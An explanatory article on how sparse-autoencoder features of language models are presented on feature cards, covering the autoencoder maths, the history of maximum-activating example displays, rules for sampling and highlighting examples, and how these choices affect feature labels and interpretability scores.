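# How sparse-autoencoder features are shown to people: feature cards and maximum-activating examples

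## What a feature card is and why people use one

A feature card, or feature dashboard, is a page of evidence about one feature, a small component of a language model's internal activity. Most of the page is text snippets on which the feature was most active, with colour marking the exact words. Researchers use the card to work out what the feature responds to. A second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts the features from the model, thousands or millions at a time.

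### Tokens, neurons and polysemanticity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. For example, "nappies" may become "n", "app" and "ies". At every token, each layer of the model computes a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. These vectors are the model's internal activity, and its prediction of the next token depends on them.

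In some layers each entry is the output of one neuron. Looking at what each neuron responds to often fails to explain the model, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Image networks also have polysemantic neurons. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on networks that classify pictures, shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

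One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few properties are present at once, but it means each neuron takes part in many combinations.

Bricken and colleagues found a second cause of polysemantic neurons, which operates even without superposition. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives better predictions.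 The Anthropic group had hoped to build models whose neurons would be readable from the start, but gave up for this reason.

### The sparse autoencoder

The group's alternative was to leave the model alone and re-describe its activity afterwards. An SAE rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, usually much larger than the number of entries in the vector. It has two halves. The encoder takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes an activation for every feature $i$:

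$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)_i$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, the two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An activation is therefore never negative, and for most features on most tokens it is exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the activations:

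$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, a vector as long as $\mathbf{x}$, which the feature contributes in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every unit of activation, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on automated descriptions of features, gives the loss in this form. Many later SAEs change the details. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists several that replace ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse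 Autoencoders* (2026) still starts from an encoder and decoder of this kind.

A tiny example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activity at some token is $\mathbf{x} = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.5)$ and the SAE has four features, with directions

- $\mathbf{d}_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$
- $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0,\ 0,\ 1)$
- $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0)$
- $\mathbf{d}_4 = (0,\ -0.6,\ -0.8)$

Let the encoder's rows equal these directions, let $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ be zero, and let every entry of $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ be −0.1. Multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by the four rows gives 2.0, 0.5, 0 and −1.36. The offset lowers these to 1.9, 0.4, −0.1 and −1.46, and ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros, leaving two active features at 1.9 and 0.4. The decoder computes $1.9\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 0.4\,\mathbf{d}_2 = (1.14,\ 1.52,\ 0.4)$, which is close to $\mathbf{x}$ but not equal to it. The error comes from the offset,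 which keeps very weak matches from activating a feature but also lowers each active feature by 0.1.

It is normally impossible to recover four activations from three numbers, because many combinations fit equally well. It becomes feasible only if we assume that few features are active at a time.

Real SAEs are far bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activity vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on a run with 4,096 features. Features differ widely in density, the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active. In that run, 168 features fired on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers left both groups out of their analysis.

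### From an index number to a meaning

The training loss doesn't specify what each feature should detect, so people have to find out after training. At that point, a feature consists of a row of encoder weights, an offset, a direction and a position in a list. For example, the first feature that Bricken and colleagues examine is identified only as number 3450 in the run they call A/1.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to work out what a feature represents. Researchers can look for the inputs that activate the feature most, or they can use the feature's direction to intervene in the model and watch what changes. Researchers who study neurons have the same two options, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026) say in *GLUScope* that looking at inputs is possibly the more common one. To do this, researchers run the model over a body of text and record which passages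 make the feature or neuron activate most strongly. For feature 3450, those passages are in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and perhaps other languages that share a script, which suggests that the feature detects Arabic script.

Testing such a hypothesis means measuring both specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is how often the supposed concept is present when the feature fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which feature 3450 is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Feature 3450 does less well on this measure because, in a handful of random examples, it failed to fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different feature fired instead.

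### A card from top to bottom

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature cards, explains their layout in its guide *SAE Features*, using feature 650 from layer 6 of the small language model GPT-2 Small. The label, at the top left of the page, briefly describes what the feature seems to respond to. For many features, a language model wrote the label after seeing the strongest examples. Visitors can vote on it or add their own, and some labels have a score of up to 100. The statistics panel gives the feature's density and the spread of its activations. Two lists of tokens, the positive and negative logits, estimate which next words the feature makes more or less likely. Another panel lists correlated neurons, which are neurons in the model whose activity tends to rise and fall with the feature's. Visitors can type a sentence into a text box to see where the feature fires in it. The longest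 panel holds the maximum-activating examples, which are text snippets with the active tokens highlighted. The page also has tools for comments, bookmarks and shared lists.

The panels draw on different kinds of evidence. The examples and statistics depend on which text someone ran through the model, while the logits come from the model's weights. The label is an interpretation, usually of the examples below it, so it doesn't independently support them. A visitor who reads the label first sees someone else's hypothesis before any data.

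### Where the format came from

Describing a unit by the inputs that activate it most is older than language models. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare it to a classic neuroscience experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. With an artificial network, researchers can search a large image collection for the pictures that activate a unit most, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the collection may not contain the most informative ones.

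*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presented an early version of the feature card for image networks. For each unit, it showed the image patches that produced the nine strongest activations in a set of test images, each beside a reconstruction of the visual pattern responsible. The nine patches for one unit seemed to have almost nothing in common, but the reconstructions revealed that the unit was responding to the grass behind the objects a person would look at first. Highlighting on a feature card serves a similar purpose, although it shows only where a feature fires and not which earlier words caused it to fire.

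Soon after, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) used coloured text in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code, then coloured each character from red to blue according to the value of a single memory cell. One cell started high at the beginning of a line and decayed until the next line break, in effect counting the line's length. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over at most 100 characters.

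Image researchers can also start from noise and synthesise a picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* compares this method with showing real examples. Synthetic pictures help separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely tends to accompany it. Real examples offer more variety and also let a researcher look at moderate and weak activations. Real snippets became the standard evidence for language models mostly because text consists of discrete tokens, which researchers cannot adjust in small steps, and attempts to carry the synthetic method over have had little success.

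In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a browsable collection of the important layers and neurons of eight image networks (InfoQ, 2020). According to OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement, the site cut the time needed to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds. It also gave every neuron its own link, so if a researcher claimed that a car detector was built from a wheel detector and a window detector, anyone could open all three and check. Letting readers check claims this way is still a good reason to publish feature cards.

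In 2022, Neel Nanda's Neuroscope similarly gave each neuron in a range of language models a page of top-activating texts. The following year, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) added explanations written by GPT-4. OpenAI published these for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, along with the tools for viewing them. Slightly more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI named polysemantic neurons as one possible obstacle, since no short phrase can describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

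The present form of the card dates from October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published an interface for every feature in 90 trained SAEs. For each feature, it showed activating examples, the feature's effect on the next token, and how predictions changed when the researchers set the feature to zero. A second view listed all the features active on each token in 25 texts.

Others soon rebuilt the interface as open-source software. Callum McDougall (2024), in *SAE-VIS*, announced a library for producing cards like Anthropic's, with an added view that ranks the features most relevant to a user's prompt. Decode Research adapted that library into *SAEDashboard*, which produces cards in bulk and in a format that Neuronpedia can load. Neuronpedia began in 2023 as Johnny Lin's project to gather explanations of individual neurons from the public, and it turned to SAE features the next year. Cards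 from different research groups look so alike because the tools that produce them are based on Anthropic's interface. The choices Anthropic made for a one-layer model in 2023 therefore still shape how people see features from much larger models.

Researchers have continued to study neurons as well as SAE features. Gerstner and Schütze built their browser because neurons in many current models multiply two internal signals, each of which can be positive or negative. The browser shows separate examples for each of the four sign combinations. In one neuron of the open model OLMo-7B, a clear connection with the word "again" appeared in only one combination, which accounted for about 17% of cases. A list of the highest positive activations would have missed it. SAE features with ReLU activations are simpler to display because their activations are never negative.

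The number of cards has grown quickly. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* reported 16 million features from a single model, and OpenAI released visualisations for the public to browse. Neuronpedia now offers search over more than 50 million features and other vectors, for models from GPT-2 Small to recent releases such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Looking at each one for a minute would take a person working 2,000 hours a year more than 400 years, so visitors search the labels or enter their own text to see which features it activates most.

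## Choosing the texts and the examples

The snippets on a feature card come from a search, and whoever sets it up chooses which text to run through the model, how much of it to use, and which of the feature's activations to display. These choices are made before anyone interprets the feature, and they can change what it appears to respond to.

### From a body of text to a set of snippets

The first step is to pick the text, and many groups use the text they trained the SAE on, or something close to it. Bricken and colleagues took 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text that had also supplied their training data. They used only ten tokens from each context (the stretch of text the model reads at one time). This spread the sample over about 10 million contexts and limited how much one document could dominate a feature's examples.

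The next step is to run the model over the text, pass each activity vector through the SAE, and record the activations. SAE training treats every vector separately, so training software can break texts up and shuffle the pieces. But a card needs the tokens in their original order. *Analyze Sparse Autoencoders*, OpenMOSS's guide to its open-source software, explains that a token means little to a person without the text around it. The guide's sample settings use 10 million or 100 million tokens, in contexts of 1,024 tokens.

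Saving every activation would take a lot of storage, since 4,096 features and 100 million tokens give about 410 billion activations, nearly all zero. Software can instead process the features in batches, which the sample configuration for *SAEDashboard* sets to 64 features each.

Some tokens have to be left out. Many models place a special marker at the start of each text, and activations there can differ from those on ordinary words. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, discarded activations on this marker when they studied Google's Gemma 2 9B, because those SAEs had not been trained on the marker.

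The software then selects examples for each feature and cuts a window of text around each one. Bricken and colleagues displayed four tokens on either side of the selected token. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a window of 21 tokens, with ten on either side. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token windows in which the active tokens could appear at any position.

The last step is to remove repeats. Web pages contain many copies of licence notices and menus, and if one of these activates a feature strongly, its copies can fill the whole list. Two high activations in the same sentence also produce nearly identical snippets. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* avoids this by requiring that the windows around the highest activations don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues removed repeated examples when they prepared material for automatic labelling,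 and dropped any feature left with fewer than 20. Removing exact copies still leaves passages that differ only in a name or a date, so a list can look more varied than it is.

### How often a feature fires in the sample

The expected number of firings is the number of tokens multiplied by the feature's density. Bricken and colleagues report typical densities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, which gives very different counts in samples of the sizes that researchers use:

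| Density | 3.1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,146 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 315 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 31 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 10 | 100 |

The right-hand column matches the Anthropic sample. A feature with a density of 1 in 100,000 fires about 1,000 times in that sample, so its top 20 examples are 2% of its firings. For a feature with a density of 1 in 1,000, the top 20 are 0.02%.

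The left-hand column matches a configuration that Neuronpedia lists on many cards, with 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens. Here the feature with a density of 1 in 100,000 fires about 31 times, so its top 20 examples are nearly two thirds of its firings. A feature with a density of 1 in a million fires about three times, so all of its firings are "top" examples, however weak. If firings were independent, such a feature would have about a 4% chance of not firing at all. In practice the chance is higher, because related words cluster in the same documents.

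The "top 20" examples on a card may be a small, extreme fraction of the feature's activations in the sample, or most of them. A reader can tell which by multiplying the feature's density by the number of tokens to get the total number of activations, provided that both figures come from the same text.

It isn't always clear whether a card's density and its examples come from the same text. One Neuronpedia card, for feature 104216 in an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, gives a density of 0.006% and the usual 24,576 prompts. If the density describes those prompts, the feature should have fired about 190 times, so rarity can't explain why the examples panel shows "No Known Activations". The card still has a label written by a language model, "phrases related to website features and user engagement", but visitors have no examples to check it against.

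At the other extreme, the example feature in the OpenMOSS guide fired 1,207,198 times in 472,725,125 tokens, a density of about 0.26%. The guide prints the five strongest snippets, which include a game won by whoever takes the last stone and a search algorithm that stops at a specified depth, and suggests that the feature detects termination conditions. This may well be right, but the five snippets show only about one in every 240,000 firings.

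### Rules for selecting the examples

When a feature fires on more examples than a card can fit, the software has to select which ones to show. Common methods are to take the examples with the highest activations, or to sample from equal activation intervals, from quantiles, or with a probability that depends on the activation.

Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times: 800 times at an activation of 1, 160 times at 5, and 40 times at 10. The card has space for 20 examples. On average, the rules would fill it as follows:

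| Rule | Weak (activation 1) | Medium (activation 5) | Strong (activation 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Three equal activation intervals | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Ten quantiles | 16 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted by activation | 8 | 8 | 4 |

**Top examples.** In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) usually show the maximum-activating examples, which they interpret as the most extreme examples of the feature. These are a good source for a first hypothesis because the pattern tends to be clearest there. In the example above, however, the top examples leave out 98% of the firings, including every weak and medium one, and would hide a second meaning that appears only at lower activations.

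Using the top-activating examples is also a convention. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used the top five sentences in part of its experiments "to keep in line with existing methods". *ScopeSAE* (2026) still gives a language model only the top-activating contexts and asks it for both a description and an interpretability score.

A variation is to draw at random from a larger pool of strong examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew ten snippets from a feature's top 100, had a language model write a description from them, and repeated this with new draws until it had five descriptions. Repeated draws show how much a description depends on which strong examples were drawn, but they reveal nothing about the rest of the feature's activation range.

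**Equal activation intervals.** Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into 11 equal slices and sampled examples from each. Templeton and colleagues also collected random examples from evenly spaced slices. Readers see every level of activation, including rare ones, but the selection can mislead them about how common each level is. In the table, strong examples take up a third of the card but make up 4% of the firings.

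The intervals also depend on a single number, the highest activation in the sample. If one more token in the example had an activation of 100, each of 11 intervals would be about 9 units wide. The weak and medium firings would share the lowest interval, the strong ones would fall in the second, and the new token would be alone in the top one. The eight intervals in between would be empty.

**Quantiles.** The software sorts the firings by strength, divides them into groups of equal size, such as ten deciles, and draws examples from each group. These examples show what the feature usually does, which for many features is to fire weakly. Drawing two examples from each decile gives the same averages as drawing 20 firings at random, but with less variation. In the example, the chance of missing every strong firing, and with them the clearest evidence, is 44% for a random draw and 36% for a decile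 draw.

Quantiles and equal intervals are easy to confuse. Paulo and colleagues say their quantile sampling follows the approach of Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, but the Anthropic slices cover equal ranges of activation rather than equal numbers of firings. The two rules can produce very different cards, as the table shows.

**Weighting by activation.** In this method, which some papers call importance sampling, the probability of drawing a firing is proportional to its activation $a_j$:

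$$p_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}$$

A firing at 10 is ten times as likely to appear as a firing at 1, so each group gets places in proportion to its total activation. In the example, the weak and medium groups each add up to 800 and the strong group to 400, so they get 8, 8 and 4 places. The card favours strong firings without excluding the others, though it can still miss a use of the feature that is both rare and weak.

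Many procedures now combine selection rules. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, supplements the top examples with weighted draws. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports that the software finds 12 top windows, removes every activation at least as high as the lowest of them, and makes seven weighted draws from what remains. The language model that writes the label receives ten of the top windows and five of the weighted ones, and the others help to test the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations.

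Bricken and colleagues used a larger mixture, of 49 examples, for automatic labels. Ten came from the top interval and two from each of 12 others. Another five were random text, and ten showed the feature's strongest tokens in different contexts, such as the word "the" outside the subject that made the feature fire. These last two groups gave the labelling model examples of where the feature doesn't respond.

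A feature must fire often enough in the text to supply a mixture of examples. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) follows the *SAEBench* recipe with 2 million tokens of web text, in which a feature that fires on 1 in 200,000 tokens fires about ten times. That is too few for the 15 examples used to label it, and a test would need more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* draws its labelling examples from about 500,000 tokens, in which a feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens fires about five times. For rare features, the amount of text therefore matters more than the selection rule.

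### What the selection rule does to the label

Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, compared several ways of choosing examples in July 2024, using SAEs for GPT-2. A language model wrote feature labels from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples, random draws from the top 200, random draws from all firings, or a half-and-half mixture. Labels based on the top examples were narrow and did worse on weaker firings, while labels based on all firings did better across the full range of activation strengths.

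Paulo and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, repeated the comparison with an SAE of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B 40 snippets for each feature and asked for a label. They then tested the labels of more than 500 features, using 100 snippets that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. In the detection test, a language model read the label and picked out the snippets on which the feature should fire. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the highlighting in a snippet marked the right tokens. A third test ranked snippets by how similar a small text-matching model found them to the label. The median scores were:

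| Source of the examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random firings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Broader sampling slightly improved the first two scores, but top examples did best on the third. Scores varied far more between features than between sampling rules. The middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83 with top examples and from 0.69 to 0.87 with quantiles. The number of examples mattered about as much as where they came from. Using 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, but using 60 did not raise it further.

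Labels from top examples had higher specificity but lower sensitivity, a trade-off that the averages don't show. They were better at ruling out text on which the feature didn't fire, but their accuracy fell faster as activations became weaker.

A label based only on a feature's top examples can miss some of what the feature responds to. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample also contained the similar-looking words "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (the television character), and the label based on it mentioned them. That label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the label from the top examples scored 0.80 and 0.74.

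For the other feature, the labelling model used the top examples to write a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. When given the wider sample, it wrote a vague label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, little better than chance.

The design of the test gave broad sampling some advantage. Paulo and colleagues took ten activating snippets from each decile, so labels based on quantiles were tested on the same mix of strong and weak activations used to write them. The EleutherAI researchers had noted of their own result that matching the two distributions should raise the score. A test on strong activations alone would probably favour labels based on the top examples. The appropriate test depends on whether someone wants to know everything that activates the feature or only what activates it strongly.

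*ScopeSAE* uses top examples both to write labels and to test them, which is harder to defend. Paulo and colleagues warn that a test on only the most activating examples would not reveal the weakness they found. A label such as "buffers" could get an excellent score because the snippets with "Buffy" would be missing from the test as well.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* covers such choices more generally. According to its subtitle, they "Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance". If so, scores from studies with different rules are not directly comparable, even when the scores have the same name.

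### How the text changes the apparent meaning

A selection rule can only choose among the firings that occur in the text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, were the first to show clearly how much the choice of text matters for language models. They studied BERT, an earlier Google model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and treated each number as the output of one neuron.

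"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, it sorted each source's sentences by activation and looked at the top ten.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had an obvious pattern in each set of texts, but the pattern differed between sets. The top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. Those from the question-answering passages began with dates and described events, including an air battle in 1940 and talks about a football stadium in 2006. Those from the novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one of these lists would have had little reason to doubt its pattern.

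To find out how common this was, the researchers had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They used 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 33 sets of top sentences for random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which source the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

| Type of set | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
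|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

People found patterns far more often in top sentences than in random ones, but the patterns didn't carry over from one source to another. Each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions produced patterns as readily as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences was no evidence that the model used that neuron for anything in particular.

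Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three reasons why one neuron's top sentences can suggest a different pattern in each text source. First, each source covers only a narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's source from its BERT vector. The neuron's top sentences therefore come from a different region of the vector space in each source. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so if one sentence about songs has a high activation, its neighbours probably do too. The top ten can then share a topic even if activation doesn't track that topic elsewhere in the space. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

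The researchers also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed those sentences.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most of the relationships found in one source were missing from at least one other. The researchers advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

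The result doesn't transfer directly to SAE features. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so there is always a top ten, even if the neuron has nothing to do with the text. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens and may not fire at all on unsuitable text, so readers can at least see that something may be wrong. The text samples used for SAEs are also usually broader than a collection of Quora questions.

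Paulo and colleagues found only a small effect when they compared two broad collections. Labels had a median detection score of 0.74 with RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, and 0.76 with the Pile. This is reassuring about the quality of labels, but a median over many features doesn't show whether the two collections led to the same label for each one. Bolukbasi and colleagues' neurons also had convincing patterns in each source, and the problem appeared only when they compared the same neuron's patterns across sources.

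Examples can also miss the setting in which a feature matters most if the texts don't include it. Templeton and colleagues collected examples for Claude 3 Sonnet from the Pile, without its "books3" portion, and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Neither contained the conversations between a "Human" and an "Assistant" on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude, and the researchers warn that the examples may not clearly show features focused on such conversations.

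Several features were active across a wide variety of these conversations. The examples for one of them came from job interviews, dialogue in games and a story about someone's assistant. A person looking at that card would probably describe the feature as responding to speakers in a dialogue. That description fits the web text but leaves out that the feature is regularly active when Claude answers a user.

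### Features that a sample misses

Paulo and colleagues also counted how many features fired at all in each text sample. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 through Gemma 2 9B in contexts of 256 tokens. In the SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of the features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

With longer contexts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% of the features never fired, presumably because some features depend on words much further back. Switching to the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, helped even more. Only 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times, even in the shorter contexts. In a layer with 131,000 features, reducing the share that never fire from 15% to 1% means that about 18,000 features would have at least one example on their cards instead of none.

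Smaller SAEs were less affected. In SAEs with about 16,000 features, only around 10% of the features fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

Researchers often call a feature "dead" if it never fires, but the label only describes the sample of text they checked. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was inactive over 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Many of these may never fire on any text. But a working feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens would have roughly a 37% chance of looking dead in a sample of that size, and researchers could only tell the difference by checking more text.

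Missing features also affect summary figures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* points out that the choice of text determines which features researchers can score, which introduces a small selection bias. An SAE's average score covers only the features that fired often enough to supply examples, so two groups that use different texts average over somewhat different sets of features.

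## Showing where a feature fires

Most feature cards use colour to show which tokens in each example the feature fired on and how strongly. Many also include a histogram, a density figure, or lists of related tokens, features and neurons. Every panel leaves something out, so two cards built from the same activations can lead readers to interpret the feature differently.

### Colour and its scale

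Templeton and colleagues shade the background of each token, from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) underlines tokens in colour instead.

In the interface by Bricken and colleagues, an orange background shows the feature's activation, and the colour of an underline shows how removing the feature changes the model's prediction of that token.

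To choose a shade, the software divides the token's activation by a maximum. This can be the feature's highest activation anywhere in the sample or the highest one in the snippet. Suppose a feature responds to volcanic eruptions and its highest activation anywhere is 50. A concert review contains the sentence "The crowd erupted when the band came back", and the feature fires weakly on three of its tokens:

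| Token | Activation | Shade on the feature's scale (maximum 50) | Shade on the snippet's scale (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| crowd | 1 | 2% | 25% |
| erupted | 4 | 8% | 100% |
| band | 2 | 4% | 50% |

On the snippet's scale, "erupted" is as dark as it would be in a report about Mount Etna where the word's activation is 50, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the feature also covers figurative eruptions. On the feature's scale, the word has only a faint tint, and the reader can see that the feature hardly responds to it.

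The choice usually matters little for the top examples, whose peaks tend to be close to the overall maximum, but much more for snippets from lower activation intervals and for sentences that visitors type in. A colour key that runs from "no activation" to "strongest activation" could describe either scale, so a card needs to state which one it uses.

Scaling the tint to each feature's maximum activation has drawbacks too. A single outlier of 500 would reduce an ordinary strong activation of 50 to a 10% tint. And since every feature has its own maximum, equally dark tokens on two cards can have very different activations. Printing the highest activation beside each snippet would solve most of these problems.

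### Thresholds, peaks and pieces of words

Some designs mark only the tokens whose activation is above a threshold. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) gave their labelling model text with angled brackets around each token whose activation exceeded 10% of the feature's overall maximum. Under that rule, the concert sentence would have no marks. Brackets also make a token at 11% of the maximum look the same as one at 100%. Bricken and colleagues kept more detail by giving their labelling model activations as whole numbers from 0 to 9.

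Many cards also highlight the peak token by putting it in bold or in the middle of the snippet. This works well for a feature that fires on one word. But the Arabic-script feature from the first section can fire on every token of a passage, and a bold peak then draws attention to a word that may be no more important than its neighbours.

Tokens don't always match letters or words. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the Arabic letter ث consists of two tokens, `\xd8` and `\xab`. The Arabic-script feature, number 3450, typically fires only on the last token of such a letter, while feature 3399 fires on the first. The two features look alike on a card that joins the tokens into one letter, but showing the tokens separately means printing codes that most readers can't interpret.

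Token boundaries can also explain an otherwise puzzling feature. One feature in the same SAE fires mostly on single digits in base64 strings, which represent data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It promotes digits as the next token much less than similar features do, because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, joins neighbouring digits, so 8 and 9 become "89". Another digit therefore never follows a single-digit token, but readers can only work this out if the card shows the token boundaries.

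Templeton and colleagues used a simplified tokenizer in their publication because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. The highlighted pieces of text in their examples may therefore differ from the model's actual tokens.

### How much of the text to show

Anthropic's 2023 interface used a window of four tokens on either side of the central token, or nine in all. Dugan and colleagues gave their labelling model up to 20 on either side, or at most 41 in all. A card with 20 examples would therefore have 180 tokens with the short windows and up to 820 with the long ones, which would take much longer to scan.

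In a model that reads from left to right, the activity at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Text to the right of an active token cannot have caused the firing. This leaves five possible causes in the nine-token window and 21 in the longer one. (BERT reads in both directions, so the rule doesn't apply to it.)

The text on the right is still useful because it shows what the model had to predict. Bricken and colleagues describe a DNA feature that fires on the punctuation `'-` in the string `5'-TCT`. The highlighted punctuation looks like a mistake until the reader sees the DNA letters that follow it. The feature fires there because the prefix indicates that DNA is coming.

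The text that causes a feature to fire may come long before the snippet shown. One feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on "bar" when the code defines `bar` as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. It also fires when `bar` calls another function that does the adding. If the definition is 30 lines earlier, a short snippet shows the highlighted name without the code that explains why the feature fired.

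Researchers can measure how much text a feature needs in order to fire. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took sequences that activated a feature and looked for the shortest ending of each that still produced at least half of the original activation. They then replaced individual tokens with filler to see which ones mattered. They mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Highlighting "stop" would not show that the feature depends on the previous word, but this kind of search could.

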